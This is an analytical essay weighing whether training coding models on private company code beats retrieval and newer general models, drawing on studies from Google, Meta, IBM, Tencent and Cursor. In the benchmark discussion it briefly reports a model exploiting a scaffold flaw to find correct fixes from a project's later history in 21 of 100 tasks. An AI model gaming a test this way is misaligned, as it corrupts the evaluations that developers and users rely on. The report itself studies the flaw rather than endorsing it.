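The views also differ on market concentration. If data advantages fade, data gives little reason to expect concentration among toolmakers or the companies that use their tools. If computing power matters most, a few companies could come to dominate toolmaking even if private code were worthless, while the companies that use the tools could still compete on fairly equal terms.

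Google has had difficulties in coding tools despite having a great deal of both data and computing power, which counts against the simple view that either one is enough to give a company an advantage.

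## What training on a company's own code adds

Kini and colleagues at Google trained Gemini, the company's general model, on about a trillion tokens of internal engineering records. They compared the result, Gemini for Google, with ordinary Gemini in the daily work of 29,000 Google programmers. IBM, Meta and Tencent have published smaller comparisons, and an academic group has run a similar study on two open-source organisations.

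### How Google trained its model

The data falls into six categories. The shares below come from a sample mixture that Kini and colleagues give only as an illustration.

| Category | Contents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code generation | Google programmers' code, with gaps for the model to fill in | 25% |
| Activity timelines | The searches, documents and tools that programmers used during a task | 23% |
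| Issues and fixes | Build errors, failed tests, bugs and style violations, each with the edit that fixed it | 22% |
| Change generation | Review comments and descriptions of changes, each with the resulting edit | 20% |
| Knowledge | Documentation, design documents, and an internal question-and-answer site | 5% |
| Logs and performance | Traces of running services, and edits that made services more efficient | 5% |

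Plain source code makes up a quarter of this mixture. Nearly two-thirds consists of records of how people found, changed or repaired code, and a company has these records only if it kept them.

Google extracts the build fixes from its snapshots of editing sessions. It trains the model to predict the programmer's repair from the broken code and the error message. The team formatted error messages like reviewers' comments so that the model could learn from both in the same way. It also scored only the tokens the programmer had changed, so the model got no credit for copying the surrounding code.

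At first the team continued training from the end of Gemini's pretraining, which damaged the model's general abilities. It then started from a copy of the model saved before the last phase of pretraining, and mixed some of Gemini's original training data into Google's own data. Gemini's usual fine-tuning followed, with extra examples from logs of Google's internal tools and from employee volunteers.

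Some of the private data made the model worse. For example, the team reconstructed the searches and reasoning that might have led to past code changes, and training on these reconstructions interfered with the model's ability to call tools. Gemini also sends each token to a few specialised parts of its network, called experts, and Google's uniform data overloaded some of them. Test scores stopped improving about 45% of the way through the run, and the team had to change how the model chose experts. Because of problems like these, a company could own similar records and still fail to benefit from them, which supports the sceptics' view that research skill is scarce.

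### The September 2025 trial

The team randomly assigned users of Google's coding agent to Gemini or Gemini for Google, without telling them which they had. It analysed seven full working days. Models based on Gemini 2.5 Pro accounted for 97% of use.

| Measure | Change with Gemini for Google |
|---|---|
| Average iterations per turn | −23.1% |
| Average time per turn | −8.9% |
| Share of the agent's lines that programmers accepted | +4.5% |
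| Share of accepted code that survived to final submission | +16.8% |
| Submitted changes that used the agent | +11–14% |

Kini and colleagues interpret the drop in iterations as programmers going back and forth with the agent less often. All the figures are relative changes, given without the underlying rates. If programmers had accepted 60% of lines from ordinary Gemini, a 4.5% rise would bring that to 62.7%. Multiplying the changes in acceptance and survival gives a rise of roughly 22% in the share of the agent's lines that reached the final code.

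The last row counts only submitted changes in which the agent took part. This count would rise if programmers let the agent write changes they would otherwise have typed themselves, even if they produced no more software. The trial therefore shows that people got more use out of the agent, but not that Google's total output grew.

### Smaller gains on benchmarks

Gemini for Google scored 5% and 4% higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on two internal benchmarks, and 5% higher on the public benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Its main advantage is therefore probably not knowledge of Google's libraries, which should have helped much more on Google's tasks than on public ones.

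One explanation is that the model learned something general about editing code from Google's records. Kini and colleagues credit the review data for a 13% gain on a public test of search-and-replace edits, although the model's score fell by 6% when the same test required another edit format. General editing skill would help a toolmaker by improving its product for every customer. But the benefit wouldn't be specific to Google's codebase, and competitors' models might learn the same skill from public pull requests.

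The internal benchmarks may also fail to measure what the model learned about Google. The team built its evaluation tasks partly from logged requests to its tools. If those requests already included the relevant files, earlier training on Google's code would help less with the tasks.

A third possibility is that the model mostly reduced retries. Google's users reported that ordinary Gemini needed many more turns to get internal build rules and imports right. An agent that guesses an import wrong can run the build, read the error and try again. A benchmark that scores only the final result would count this as a success, even though the programmer had to wait through the extra rounds. This would explain how iterations could fall by 23% while benchmark scores rose by only 5%. It would also mean that some of the benefit came from facts a tool could look up, so retrieval might provide them without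 training.

### Weaknesses of the trial

Google designed and ran the trial of its own product, and outsiders can't check the confidential data. Seven working days is also too short to show whether the surviving code was harder to maintain.

The control group is a bigger problem. Its members complained that quality had dropped, and some looked for workarounds to "restore access" to Gemini for Google. They had evidently used it before, so for them the trial measured the effect of losing a familiar tool. Their habits, and perhaps the software around the model, may have adapted to Gemini for Google, which would exaggerate its advantage. Successful workarounds would shrink the measured advantage if the analysis still counted those people as users of ordinary Gemini. It isn't clear which effect was larger.

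Kini and colleagues considered a comparison with retrieval outside their paper's scope. They also didn't train a version on an equal amount of extra public code, which would have shown how much of the gain required private data. Gemini 3 was available by the time they published, but they kept Gemini 2.5 Pro as the baseline because their internal benchmark data was most complete for it. These results don't show whether Gemini 3 would have closed the gap, or whether training it on the same records would have produced a similar gain.

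The trial is still good evidence that training on Google's records improved on Gemini 2.5 Pro in everyday use, because it was large and randomised and all the measures moved in the same direction. It is much weaker evidence about how much better the resulting model was than the best alternative Google could have used.

### Loss of general ability

Training on narrow data can make a model worse at everything else, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Google's first attempt is a severe example. The scores below are percentages of tasks solved on the first try.

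| Test | Gemini | Plain continued training | Earlier checkpoint and original data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data science | 45.8 | 11.9 | 39.0 |
| Writing code from a description | 74.6 | 36.3 | 70.3 |
| Competitive programming | 16.6 | 1.3 | 12.0 |

The two changes recovered 80% of the lost points in data science, 89% in writing code from a description and 70% in competitive programming. Kini and colleagues don't report how much each change contributed.

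The paper concludes that the final model kept Gemini's reasoning ability. The model's slightly higher scores on abstract puzzles and graduate-level questions broadly support this. But it scored 16% lower than Gemini on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in many subjects, and 6% lower on olympiad mathematics. Google may not mind if its coding agent gets worse at olympiad problems, but the loss would matter more in a general product, or for an agent that has to handle an unfamiliar problem during a coding task.

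Most companies can't copy Google's remedy, because they have neither an early checkpoint of a leading model nor its original training data. They have to fine-tune a finished model, usually an open-weight one. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) did this in *RAG or Fine-tuning* with six small models, using code from the Tencent department that runs the messaging service WeChat. Fine-tuning lowered the models' average score on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, from 44.7% to 34.0%. One model's score fell by more than half, while another lost about five points and got slightly better at predicting what a piece of code does. The models translated between programming languages almost as well as before. A company could reduce the harm by using its tuned model only for the tasks it was trained on and a general model for the rest.

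### Google's editor features and code migrations

Google also trains models for narrower tools. Tabachnyk and colleagues fine-tuned the company's code-completion model on editing histories recorded keystroke by keystroke. These contain half-typed lines and temporarily broken code, the kind of input the model gets in use. By March 2025, accepted suggestions made up 28.7% of the characters programmers added, counting typed text and short pastes.

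It's unclear how much of this is due to the keystroke data, because Tabachnyk and colleagues don't compare models with and without it. They report gains from ordinary engineering. Reusing earlier predictions as the programmer typed raised the acceptance rate by 17% and the AI-written share of code by 41%. Choosing better surrounding code for the prompt raised them by a further 5% and 11%.

Transform Code edits code in response to a written request, and its model had already trained on Google's internal code before the team corrected it with volunteers' rewrites. In a randomised test, adding 400 of these rewrites to the training data raised the acceptance rate from 55% to 63%. That is a relative gain of about 15%, compared with the 4.5% rise in acceptance in the Gemini for Google trial. The two tools and their starting points are too different for a fair comparison, but a few hundred examples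 of the right kind can clearly matter a great deal. The wrong kind can do harm, as acceptance fell slightly when the team added examples to teach the model to hold a conversation.

Programmers who adopted Transform Code later submitted 17.5% more changes a month than non-adopters, after adjusting for their earlier output and other differences. This figure estimates the effect of using the feature at all, including everything Gemini could already do, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of private training. Programmers also chose when to adopt the feature, and may have done so just as they started a busy period of coding, which would inflate the estimate.

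Code migrations, in which programmers make the same kind of change across a large codebase, look like an ideal use for training on a company's own code. *Accelerating code migrations with AI* (Nikolov and Taneja, 2024) describes how Google Ads converted its 32-bit identification numbers to 64 bits before they ran out. The numbers appeared in tens of thousands of places, often as ordinary integers that were hard to search for. An engineer first listed the files that probably needed changing. A Gemini model fine-tuned on Google's code then proposed edits in response to several prompts, while other software compiled the results and ran the tests. When something failed, the model tried to repair it, using what it had learned from past failures and fixes. Engineers and reviewers checked what remained.

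The model wrote 80% of the code changes, and the engineers estimated that the migration took half as long as it would have by hand. Kini and colleagues add that a migration between two versions of a testing framework covered 5,359 files in three months, and that programmers committed about 87% of the AI-written code without changes. The results are impressive for the whole system, but neither account compares the tuned model with an ordinary one in the same system. The automatic testing and retrying would help any model.

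### Results from other companies

Meta has been tuning models on its own code for years. *AI-assisted Code Authoring at Scale* (2023) describes an autocomplete tool that Meta fine-tuned on its internal repository to handle languages such as Hack. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues tuned an open-weight Llama model to make the edits that reviewers ask for (*AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale*, 2025). They trained it first on Meta's code and then on pairs of comments and fixes, using 2,900 pairs for one version and 64,000 for another.

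| Model | Exact matches with the programmer's fix | Share of actionable comments where the author used the AI's fix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, not tuned | 59.2% | 10.5% |
| Llama, 2,900 pairs | 63.1% | 16.1% |
| Llama, 64,000 pairs | 68.0% | 19.75% |

GPT-4o sometimes solved a problem correctly but used an outdated PHP function where Meta's programmers would have used a newer Hack one. The tuned models had learned to use the newer functions. Ordinary Gemini had similar trouble with Google's build rules.

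The comparison has two main weaknesses. First, Llama and GPT-4o are different models, and there are no results for an untuned Llama. GPT-4o was one of the best coding models when the work began, so Llama probably started behind, in which case the table understates what the private data added. Second, Meta introduced the models one after another between October 2024 and March 2025 instead of assigning them at random, so use could have grown because people got used to the tool. However, use stayed flat over two successive periods with GPT-4o, at 10.7% and 10.5%, and jumped only when the tuned model arrived.

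*Automated Customization of LLMs for Enterprise Code Repositories Using Semantic Scopes* (Finkler, Janssen and colleagues at IBM, 2026) covers two much smaller codebases, a database system with 13 million lines of C and C++ and a Java product with 1.3 million lines. The researchers used software to cut the code at natural boundaries, such as the start of a list of arguments, and to train models with 8 billion parameters to finish the list or other unit and then stop. The table shows how many single-character edits would turn the best-matching opening part of one model's output into the correct code, so lower is better. The model is Granite.

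| Code to complete | C/C++, before and after tuning | Java, before and after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments of a function call | 84 → 42 | 40 → 21 |
| Logging statement | 347 → 129 | 40 → 29 |
| Body of a function | 404 → 321 | 343 → 224 |
| Body of a "for" loop | 284 → 238 | 142 → 153 |
| Body of an "if" | 188 → 229 | 132 → 144 |
| Body of an "else" | 186 → 189 | 60 → 78 |

Tuning helped most with function calls and logging, where the right answer depends on the company's own names and conventions. Ordinary loops and branches improved little or got worse. This fits the earlier Microsoft result, in which unfamiliar private code mainly hurt predictions of names. The test sets had only 173 and 156 cases, so some of the smaller differences may be noise.

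Finkler and colleagues also report a much larger improvement when the full output is measured. For C and C++ function calls, the number of edits needed fell from 9,834 to 45. Most of this improvement came from the model learning to stop, since the untuned model kept writing long after it had finished the call. Tuning on public benchmarks brought similar drops, so this part of the gain is weak evidence for the value of private code.

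In Wang and colleagues' Tencent experiment, fine-tuning raised the share of next lines that the models predicted exactly from 24.8% to 44.2%. This gain may be overstated because the researchers assigned files to training and testing at random, so near-copies of a test file could have ended up in the training data. Finkler and colleagues found that even leaving other parts of a test file in the training data made test results better than what programmers experienced.

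The best-controlled study is an academic paper, *Why Personalizing Deep Learning-Based Code Completion Tools Matters* (Giagnorio, Martin-Lopez and Bavota, 2025). It used the histories of 136 programmers at two open-source organisations, Apache and Spring. The researchers trained models on older changes and tested them on newer ones, as a company would have to. Tuning a small model on the organisation's code raised the share of completions that exactly matched the programmer's code by an average of 7.8 percentage points at Apache and 2.8 at Spring. A few programmers account for much of the Apache average, including one whose rate rose from 26.4% to 83.4%. The median gain there was 4.0 points.

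They then gave the same model an equal number of extra examples from unrelated projects. For 12 of the 20 programmers in this comparison, the model trained on the organisation's code did significantly better, and it never did significantly worse. The gain therefore came from the content of the code as well as from the extra training. Google's trial lacks this comparison. However, the models had between 60 million and 7 billion parameters, and the code was public, so the study can't show what private code would add to a leading model.

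Companies have also been able to buy model training on their own code. In August 2024, GitHub (2024) announced a limited beta that let Copilot Enterprise customers fine-tune a model on their repositories. Microsoft (2024) said that one customer's data would never be used to train another customer's model, so each customer's code benefits only that customer.

### How much private code is enough

Wang and colleagues measured the effect of training on a company's own code most directly, by fine-tuning three small models on 30,000, 60,000, 90,000 and 120,000 of Tencent's files. Training on the first 30,000 files, or about 100 million tokens, raised the exact-match rate by 65%. Training on all 120,000 raised it by about 84%, so roughly three-quarters of the gain came from the first quarter of the data. The last 30,000 files added only 0.35 percentage points.

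IBM's results also suggest that a company doesn't need an enormous codebase to benefit. The edits needed for function calls fell by about half in both repositories, even though one had ten times as many lines as the other. Finkler and colleagues extracted at least as many training examples from the smaller repository as from the larger one, though, by cutting the same code in many places.

At Meta, training a model on 22 times as many examples raised its benchmark score by a further 4.9 points. The benchmark had 206 cases, so the two tuned models differed by ten cases, which could easily be chance. The rise in actual use from 16.1% to 19.75% is better evidence that the extra examples helped. Most of the examples took little time to collect. Paid annotators spent 14 weeks building a set of 18,000 pairs, then a small model trained on their judgements picked out another 46,000 in less than a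 day.

More relevant training data can partly make up for having less of it. When Giagnorio and colleagues held the number of examples constant, training on a programmer's own past changes helped more than training on a random sample of the organisation's. For most programmers, though, the organisation's full dataset worked better than their own changes because it was much larger.

For plain source code, a company with a few million lines may get most of the available benefit, and Google's billions of lines would give it little extra. But this conclusion is based on results from small models, which may run out of capacity sooner than large ones. It also may not apply to records of how people work, which make up most of Google's dataset. That dataset is about 2,500 times the size of Tencent's. Kini and colleagues compared different mixtures of data on smaller models, but they don't report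 how performance changed with the total amount of data. In the other Tencent study, which used corrections to a tool's suggestions, performance was still improving at 200,000 examples.

If these records are what matters, what a company has chosen to log may be more important than how much code it has. Jane Street has just over 500 OCaml programmers, according to OCaml's case study, a tiny number compared with Google's programming staff. But Gulati reports that Jane Street's workspace snapshots also record whether the code builds, which gives it the data for build fixes much like Google's. A firm that starts today could collect the same kind of data, but would need time to accumulate it.

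### A trial that would settle the question

A better trial would recruit programmers who had never used the company's tuned model and assign them to four groups. Everyone would have the same agent, with the same ability to search the company's code.

| Group | Model | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| A | The newest general model | The realistic alternative |
| B | The same model, with further training on public code | Shows what extra training does by itself |
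| C | The same model, with further training on a tenth of the private records | Shows what a smaller company might gain |
| D | The same model, with further training on all the private records | Shows the full effect |

Groups B and D would train on the same number of tokens, so comparing them would measure the value of private data. Comparing D with C would measure the value of having a lot of it. The company would assign whole teams to each group to prevent people from sharing one model's output with colleagues in another group. The trial should run for several months and count all finished work, not just work that involved the agent, including later bugs and reversals. The company would repeat the trial with the next general model to see whether the gain reappeared.

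Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose the standard deviation of the number of changes programmers complete in a month equals the average. Detecting a 5% increase with 80% probability, at the usual significance threshold, would then take about 6,300 programmers in each of four groups, or 25,000 in total. Adjusting for each person's earlier output could halve that if past and present output have a correlation of 0.7, but assigning whole teams would raise it again. Google has already run a trial of this size. Smaller companies would need to pool their results or settle for detecting only large effects. About 510 programmers per group would be enough to detect an increase of 17.5%.

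## Whether retrieval and newer general models make private training unnecessary

The more a vendor's coding agent can find by searching a company's private code, the less training on that code can add. General models also keep improving, so a company that trains its own model has to consider how long it will stay better than new general models.

### How an agent works in an unfamiliar codebase

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, present a benchmark of 1,865 programming tasks. One comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every published book. The site gets book details from Amazon and a database called ISBNdb, and the task is to add Google Books as a fallback. Open Library's code is public, but an agent would go about this kind of task in much the same way in a private codebase:

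1. It reads the task and any instructions the programmers have written for the project, such as how to run the tests.
2. It searches the code for "ISBNdb", opens the files that mention it, and works out how the site fetches and stores book details.
3. It edits several files, following the pattern of the existing sources.
4. It runs the tests, reads any errors and tries again.
5. It submits its edits.

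The model only produces text. Software around it, called a scaffold, runs each command and adds the output to the model's input, as Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) explain in *SERA*. A session often takes up 32,000 tokens or more.

Searching gives the agent exact names, current code and real error messages. In the Open Library task, it can find the list of accepted sources, but not the rule that the site should fall back to Google Books only when a request sets two particular options, or the name the tests expect for the new function. The benchmark supplies such details in a human-written list of requirements. When Deng and colleagues removed these lists and the specified names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 22.7% to 8.2%. Part of the drop came from tests that reject valid solutions with different names. The rest probably reflects decisions that nobody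 had yet written into the code, which training on the old code wouldn't have supplied either.

The reasons for past decisions are also hard to find. Suppose an insurer's payment program waits 30 seconds before retrying, because a partner bank once locked accounts after rapid attempts. An agent might remove the delay as wasteful. If someone explained the delay in a code review, an agent could find the explanation or a model could be trained on it, but neither retrieval nor training helps if only a colleague remembers the reason. Training has a clearer advantage with conventions that nobody states but thousands of reviews illustrate, because a search returns only a few of those reviews, and only if the agent looks for them.

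Even when useful records exist, agents may choose the wrong ones. *SWE Context Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can reuse past work, using 376 tasks related to earlier ones. Agents solved the most tasks when given a summary of the right earlier task. When they had to find useful material themselves, the gains were often small, and irrelevant material sometimes worsened their results.

Companies and toolmakers can work on these weaknesses without training on private code. *Probe-and-Refine Tuning of Repository Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026) leaves the agent unchanged and tries to improve the written instructions. *SWE-QA-Pro* (2026) trains a small model to explore repositories, first on 1,000 example sessions from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and then with reinforcement learning on 464 more questions. Exploring is a general skill, so a model could probably learn it on one company's code and use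 it on another's.

Agents still have plenty of room to improve at answering difficult questions about codebases. On Scale Labs' *SWE Atlas*, which tests this skill, the highest score is 45.4, by GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex tool. GPT-5.4 scored 40.8 in Codex and 36.3 in a different scaffold, so the surrounding software matters too. The list doesn't include the newest models.

### Fine-tuning and retrieval on the same code

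In 2023, coding tools could pass a model only about 150 lines of code at a time, according to *What GitHub Copilot Lacks* (Jonathan, 2023). Jonathan was writing for Codeium, a toolmaker that was promoting fine-tuning on customers' code, but he thought choosing better context would solve most problems with private code and fine-tuning "could be an extra bump". Models can now take in far more. Claude Fable 5.1 accepts a million tokens, according to Morph, which sells access to models and a code-search tool.

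In the Tencent experiment that fine-tuned six small models (0.5 to 7 billion parameters) on WeChat's code, Wang and colleagues also tested retrieval on the same private C++ files. They split 120,000 files into about 915,000 pieces, mostly single functions and classes. For each test question, software found the five pieces most similar to the 20 lines before the cursor and added them to the input. They tried keyword search, which matches exact words, and several kinds of embeddings. The table gives the average share of lines that the models predicted exactly.

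| Retrieval method | Without fine-tuning | With fine-tuning | Gain from fine-tuning, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8% | 44.2% | 19.4 |
| UniXcoder embeddings | 41.6% | 52.1% | 10.4 |
| CoCoSoDa embeddings | 49.2% | 56.5% | 7.3 |
| Keyword search | 53.8% | 57.4% | 3.7 |

Retrieval with keyword search beat fine-tuning, and fine-tuning added less as retrieval improved. Good retrieval eliminated about four-fifths of the gain from fine-tuning. But retrieval with one type of embedding did no better than adding random code. A company that compares a tuned model with a poor search system will therefore overestimate the value of training.

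The test probably overstates how well retrieval works. The near-copies of test files that may have inflated the gain from fine-tuning could also help retrieval, which can put a near-copy of the answer in the model's prompt. Predicting one line is also much easier than changing several files. *A Deep Dive into Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Code Completion* (2025), another study of WeChat's code, supports the result for keyword search, which worked well with every model. Search by meaning became more effective as the models got more capable.

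Fine-tuning took longer to set up than retrieval but didn't slow the model down afterwards. Training took between 3.5 and 41.4 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with two minutes to build the keyword index. Retrieval increased the average input from 246 tokens to about 2,500 and cut the number of tokens the model processed per second by 78%. The slowdown matters for suggestions that have to appear as someone types. Kini and colleagues cite speed as one reason for using their tuned model in a Google feature that adapts pasted code to its new location.

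The amount of code mattered more for retrieval than for fine-tuning. The last 30,000 files improved keyword retrieval by 2.3 points but fine-tuning by only 0.35. A company with a very large codebase may therefore have an advantage from search alone, with any model it rents.

Shen and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, tested training in agents that could also search the code. They asked GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model with 110 billion parameters, to make changes starting from random functions in a project. The model described each change as a pull request, then tried to reproduce the change from that description. The researchers trained Qwen 3-32B, a smaller open-weight model, on 8,000 of these recorded sessions per project. This cost about $1,300 per project and required no human records.

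The smaller model roughly matched its teacher. It solved 52.2% of tasks from the web framework Django, compared with the teacher's 51.2%. On Sympy, a mathematics library, it solved 51.1% to the teacher's 48.9%, and on Sphinx, a documentation tool, 37.1% to the teacher's 43.5%. All three differences are small relative to the variation between runs. When the team trained the same model on sessions from other projects, it didn't reach the teacher's score on Django even with 16,000 examples. This result is a better guide to the value of specialised training, because it shows that training on Django taught the agent something useful that it wasn't getting by searching.

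Two features of this experiment probably exaggerate the benefit. The agents were limited to 32,000 tokens, which favours a model already trained on the project. The training sessions also used snapshots of each project from throughout the period the test tasks cover. Shen and colleagues say the training data contained no information about the test problems, but the later snapshots would already include the fixes for earlier bugs. On the other hand, Qwen had probably already been trained on Django's code, so specialised training might help more on private code.

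Shen and colleagues compared small specialised models only with other open-weight models, so their evidence doesn't support their conclusion that such a model can beat leading proprietary systems on a team's own code. Strong general agents may already find most of what they need. When Morph added its search tool to agents in March 2026, the agents' scores on SWE-Bench Pro rose by only 2.1 to 2.2 points, although the tool also cut the time taken with Claude Opus 4.6 by 28%.

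### Code that models cannot have seen

SWE-Bench Pro includes 276 tasks from the private code of 18 startups and 731 published tasks from 11 open-source projects, which allows a rough comparison between private and public code. The two sets contain different tasks, but each model in the table below used the same scaffold for both. The 2025 scores are from Deng and colleagues, who stopped agents after 50 turns. The 2026 public scores are from Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* leaderboard, and the 2026 private scores are from Morph's September copy of the private leaderboard.

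| Model | Public tasks | Private tasks | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | 22.7% | 17.8% | 4.9 |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 25.9% | 15.7% | 10.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (2026) | 51.9% | 47.1% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.4 (2026) | 59.1% | 43.4% | 15.7 |
| Muse Spark (2026) | 55.0% | 44.7% | 10.3 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (2026) | 61.5% | 51.5% | 10.0 |

Every model scored lower on private code than on public code, though the gap for Opus 4.6 could be chance. The best private score rose from 17.8% to 51.5% in about a year. That gain is much larger than the gap between public and private scores, and nearly as large as the gain in the best public score. Some of it came from a new scaffold and probably from longer sessions, but general models also got much better at working on code they had almost certainly never trained on. Neither leaderboard includes Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 89.9% on the public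 tasks in its developer's own set-up.

Unfamiliarity is only one plausible cause of the remaining gap of about ten points. The private tasks may also be harder. Even among the public projects, every model solved fewer than 10% of the tasks in some, while the best models solved more than half in others. With so few projects in each set, the choice of projects alone could produce a ten-point gap.

The public answers may also have been in the models' training data. Deng and colleagues chose public projects whose licences discourage companies from training on the code, but the code is still online. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes growing contamination of an earlier benchmark built from public code. Morph also reports that the scaffold used for the four 2026 models had a flaw that sometimes let agents find the correct fix during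 the test by searching a project's later history. One user found that Opus 4.6 exploited this flaw in 21 of 100 tasks. The scaffold's maintainers fixed it in March 2026, but it's unclear which version produced the published scores, or whether the private tasks had the same problem.

Broken tasks are another complication. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken, for example because the tests require details that the instructions omit. OpenAI audited only the public set, so the share in the private set could be higher or lower.

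Scale also has 858 unpublished tasks from 12 other open-source projects. If models did as badly on these as on the startups' code, unfamiliarity with private code would be a less likely explanation for the gap. A more direct test would be to train a model on the startups' code and measure how much the gap narrowed.

### How tuned models age

When a better base model comes out, a company can reuse its training data but not the parameters it has tuned, so Google has to repeat its training for each new version of Gemini. A keyword index or a file of project instructions works with a new model straight away. A company that rents its model may also have no choice about when to switch models. OpenAI removed GPT-5.4 from Codex on August 31, 2026, according to Morph, when the model was still second on Scale's public leaderboard.

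In this example, the 5% gain from private training is close to what Google's model achieved on internal benchmarks, and the other numbers are assumed. A company gives its agents 20,000 tasks a month. The current general model completes 50% of them, and private training raises this by 5%, to 52.5%. A new general model then comes out that completes 15% more than the old general model, or 57.5%. Privately training the new model takes two months and again adds 5%. Another general model will replace this one after six months.

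| Choice | Completion rate | Tasks completed in six months |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old tuned model | 52.5% | 63,000 |
| Switch to the new model | 57.5% | 69,000 |
| Switch, then retrain | 57.5% for two months, then 60.4% | 71,300 |

Suppose each extra completed task is worth $50. Switching is then worth $300,000 without any training, and retraining is worth another $115,000. Retraining therefore pays only if data preparation, training and testing together cost less than $115,000. If training added only 1% to the new model, it would be worth $23,000. A company with a twentieth as many tasks would gain $5,750 from the full 5%, which would cover the $1,300 that Shen and colleagues spent per project, but not two months of an engineer's salary.

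The assumed 15% gain from a new model may be too low. OpenAI reports that the best score on SWE-Bench Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, though the benchmark's flaws make that figure less reliable. Faster progress makes a tuned model obsolete sooner, which leaves less time to benefit from each round of retraining.

The example also assumes that the company can tune the new model. Google can do this with Gemini, but most companies can fully retrain only open-weight models, which start with lower scores. In the developer-reported scores that Morph lists, Opus 5.5 has 89.9% on the public tasks, and the best open-weight model, Beam 1.0, has 66.1%. Private training would have to improve Beam's score by 36% to match Opus 5.5. For a company limited to open-weight models, renting the best general model and giving it good search tools looks like the better choice, unless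 the company needs very fast responses or can't let its code leave its own computers.

### The missing experiment

No study covered here tests whether private training still helps when an agent has both good retrieval and a new base model. That test would require eight versions of the same agent, covering every combination of old or new base model, with or without private training, and with or without retrieval.

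The table shows two possible outcomes. The old model's figures are rounded from the Tencent study's results with keyword search, and the new model's are invented.

| Base model | Retrieval | Gain from training, if it lasts | Gain from training, if new models replace it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | 19 points | 19 points |
| Old | Yes | 4 points | 4 points |
| New | No | 19 points | 15 points |
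| New | Yes | 4 points | 0 points |

The last row matters most because a company would normally use the new model with retrieval. The 15-point gain in the row above it could look like strong evidence for private training even if training added nothing in practice. The gain from training could also grow if stronger models learn more from the same records.

Both base models should train on the same private data. The test tasks should be newer than that data, so that neither training nor retrieval can supply the answers. An agent can't work without seeing any code, so the versions without retrieval should get the files they need to change but no way to search the rest. The versions with retrieval should be able to search reviews and documents as well as code. Otherwise, a gain from training might only show that the tuned model had access to more information.

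The startups' 276 tasks would be far too few to detect a fall in the gain from four points to zero. That would take about 4,900 tasks for each version, or fewer if every version were tested on the same tasks. Google has the private records, several generations of Gemini and enough logged work to build such a test, but its published trial covers at most two of the eight versions.

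## Whether usage data keeps a leading tool ahead

A company that trains a model on its own code has to start again whenever a better model comes out. A toolmaker also has to retrain, but its customers constantly supply new data. Cursor has published the most detailed accounts of how a toolmaker can use this data, though nearly all the figures in them are the company's own results for its own product. Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026. Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*, reports that the product is now called Grok Build, but the accounts of its training use the old name.

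### Training on accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's autocomplete, Tab, runs every time a programmer types a character or moves the cursor. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that it handles over 400 million requests a day. Programmers accept a suggestion by pressing the Tab key, so Cursor learns whether they wanted each one without asking.

Cursor uses these reactions for reinforcement learning, which assigns each outcome a number called a reward. Suppose Cursor wants Tab to show a suggestion only if the programmer has at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In a simplified example, the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 for showing nothing. If p is the chance of acceptance, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

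0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so training pushes the model to show nothing when p is lower. Cursor's actual reward also accounts for the size of the suggestion and for jumps to other places in the code.

Jackson and colleagues contrast this with GitHub Copilot, which in 2022 used a separate filter. The filter calculated a score from 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the programmer had accepted the previous suggestion, and blocked suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted the model itself to decide whether to show a suggestion, using everything it had learned about code.

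The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than the old one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). For example, programmers who had accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions would now see 79, accept about 30 and reject about 49 instead of 70. This helps anyone who finds bad suggestions distracting. But most of the improvement seems to come from withholding bad suggestions rather than writing better ones, unless the accepted suggestions also got longer or more useful.

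### Training Composer on users' responses

Cursor does something similar with its coding agent, Composer, as Jackson and colleagues describe:

1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and records how they respond.
2. It collects billions of tokens from these sessions and turns the responses into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's parameters to make well-received behaviour more likely.
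4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. It releases the new version, and the cycle starts again.

A cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions a day. Cursor reports these results for Composer 1.5 from an A/B test, which compares outcomes between users given different versions.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits stay in the codebase | +2.28% |
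| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time (latency) | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small. If 80% of edits had stayed in the codebase before, a 2.28% rise would bring that to 81.8%. The shorter wait may also have caused some of the drop in complaints. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, the number of users or the margins of error.

Cursor also doesn't say how many cycles these gains took. A 2% improvement every five hours would soon put it far ahead of everyone else, but if that 2% took months of cycles, switching to a better base model would matter much more.

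### Fresh feedback and stored records

Both training systems need reactions to the current model, which researchers call on-policy data. The reason is in the rule that Cursor uses to improve Tab:

direction of improvement = average of (reward × direction that makes the suggestion more likely)

The average has to cover the current model's suggestions, weighted by how often it makes each one. An update changes these frequencies, so the old records describe the previous model.

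Suppose the old model suggested A in 99% of cases and B in 1%, and the new model suggests each half the time. A toolmaker could still use the old records to estimate how users would react to the new model, by giving each record of B a weight of 50 and each record of A a weight of about a half. But the estimate would then depend mostly on the few records of B. By a standard formula, 10,000 old records would give an estimate only about as precise as 400 new ones would. If the new model also made a suggestion C that the old one never made, the old records would contain no reactions to it.

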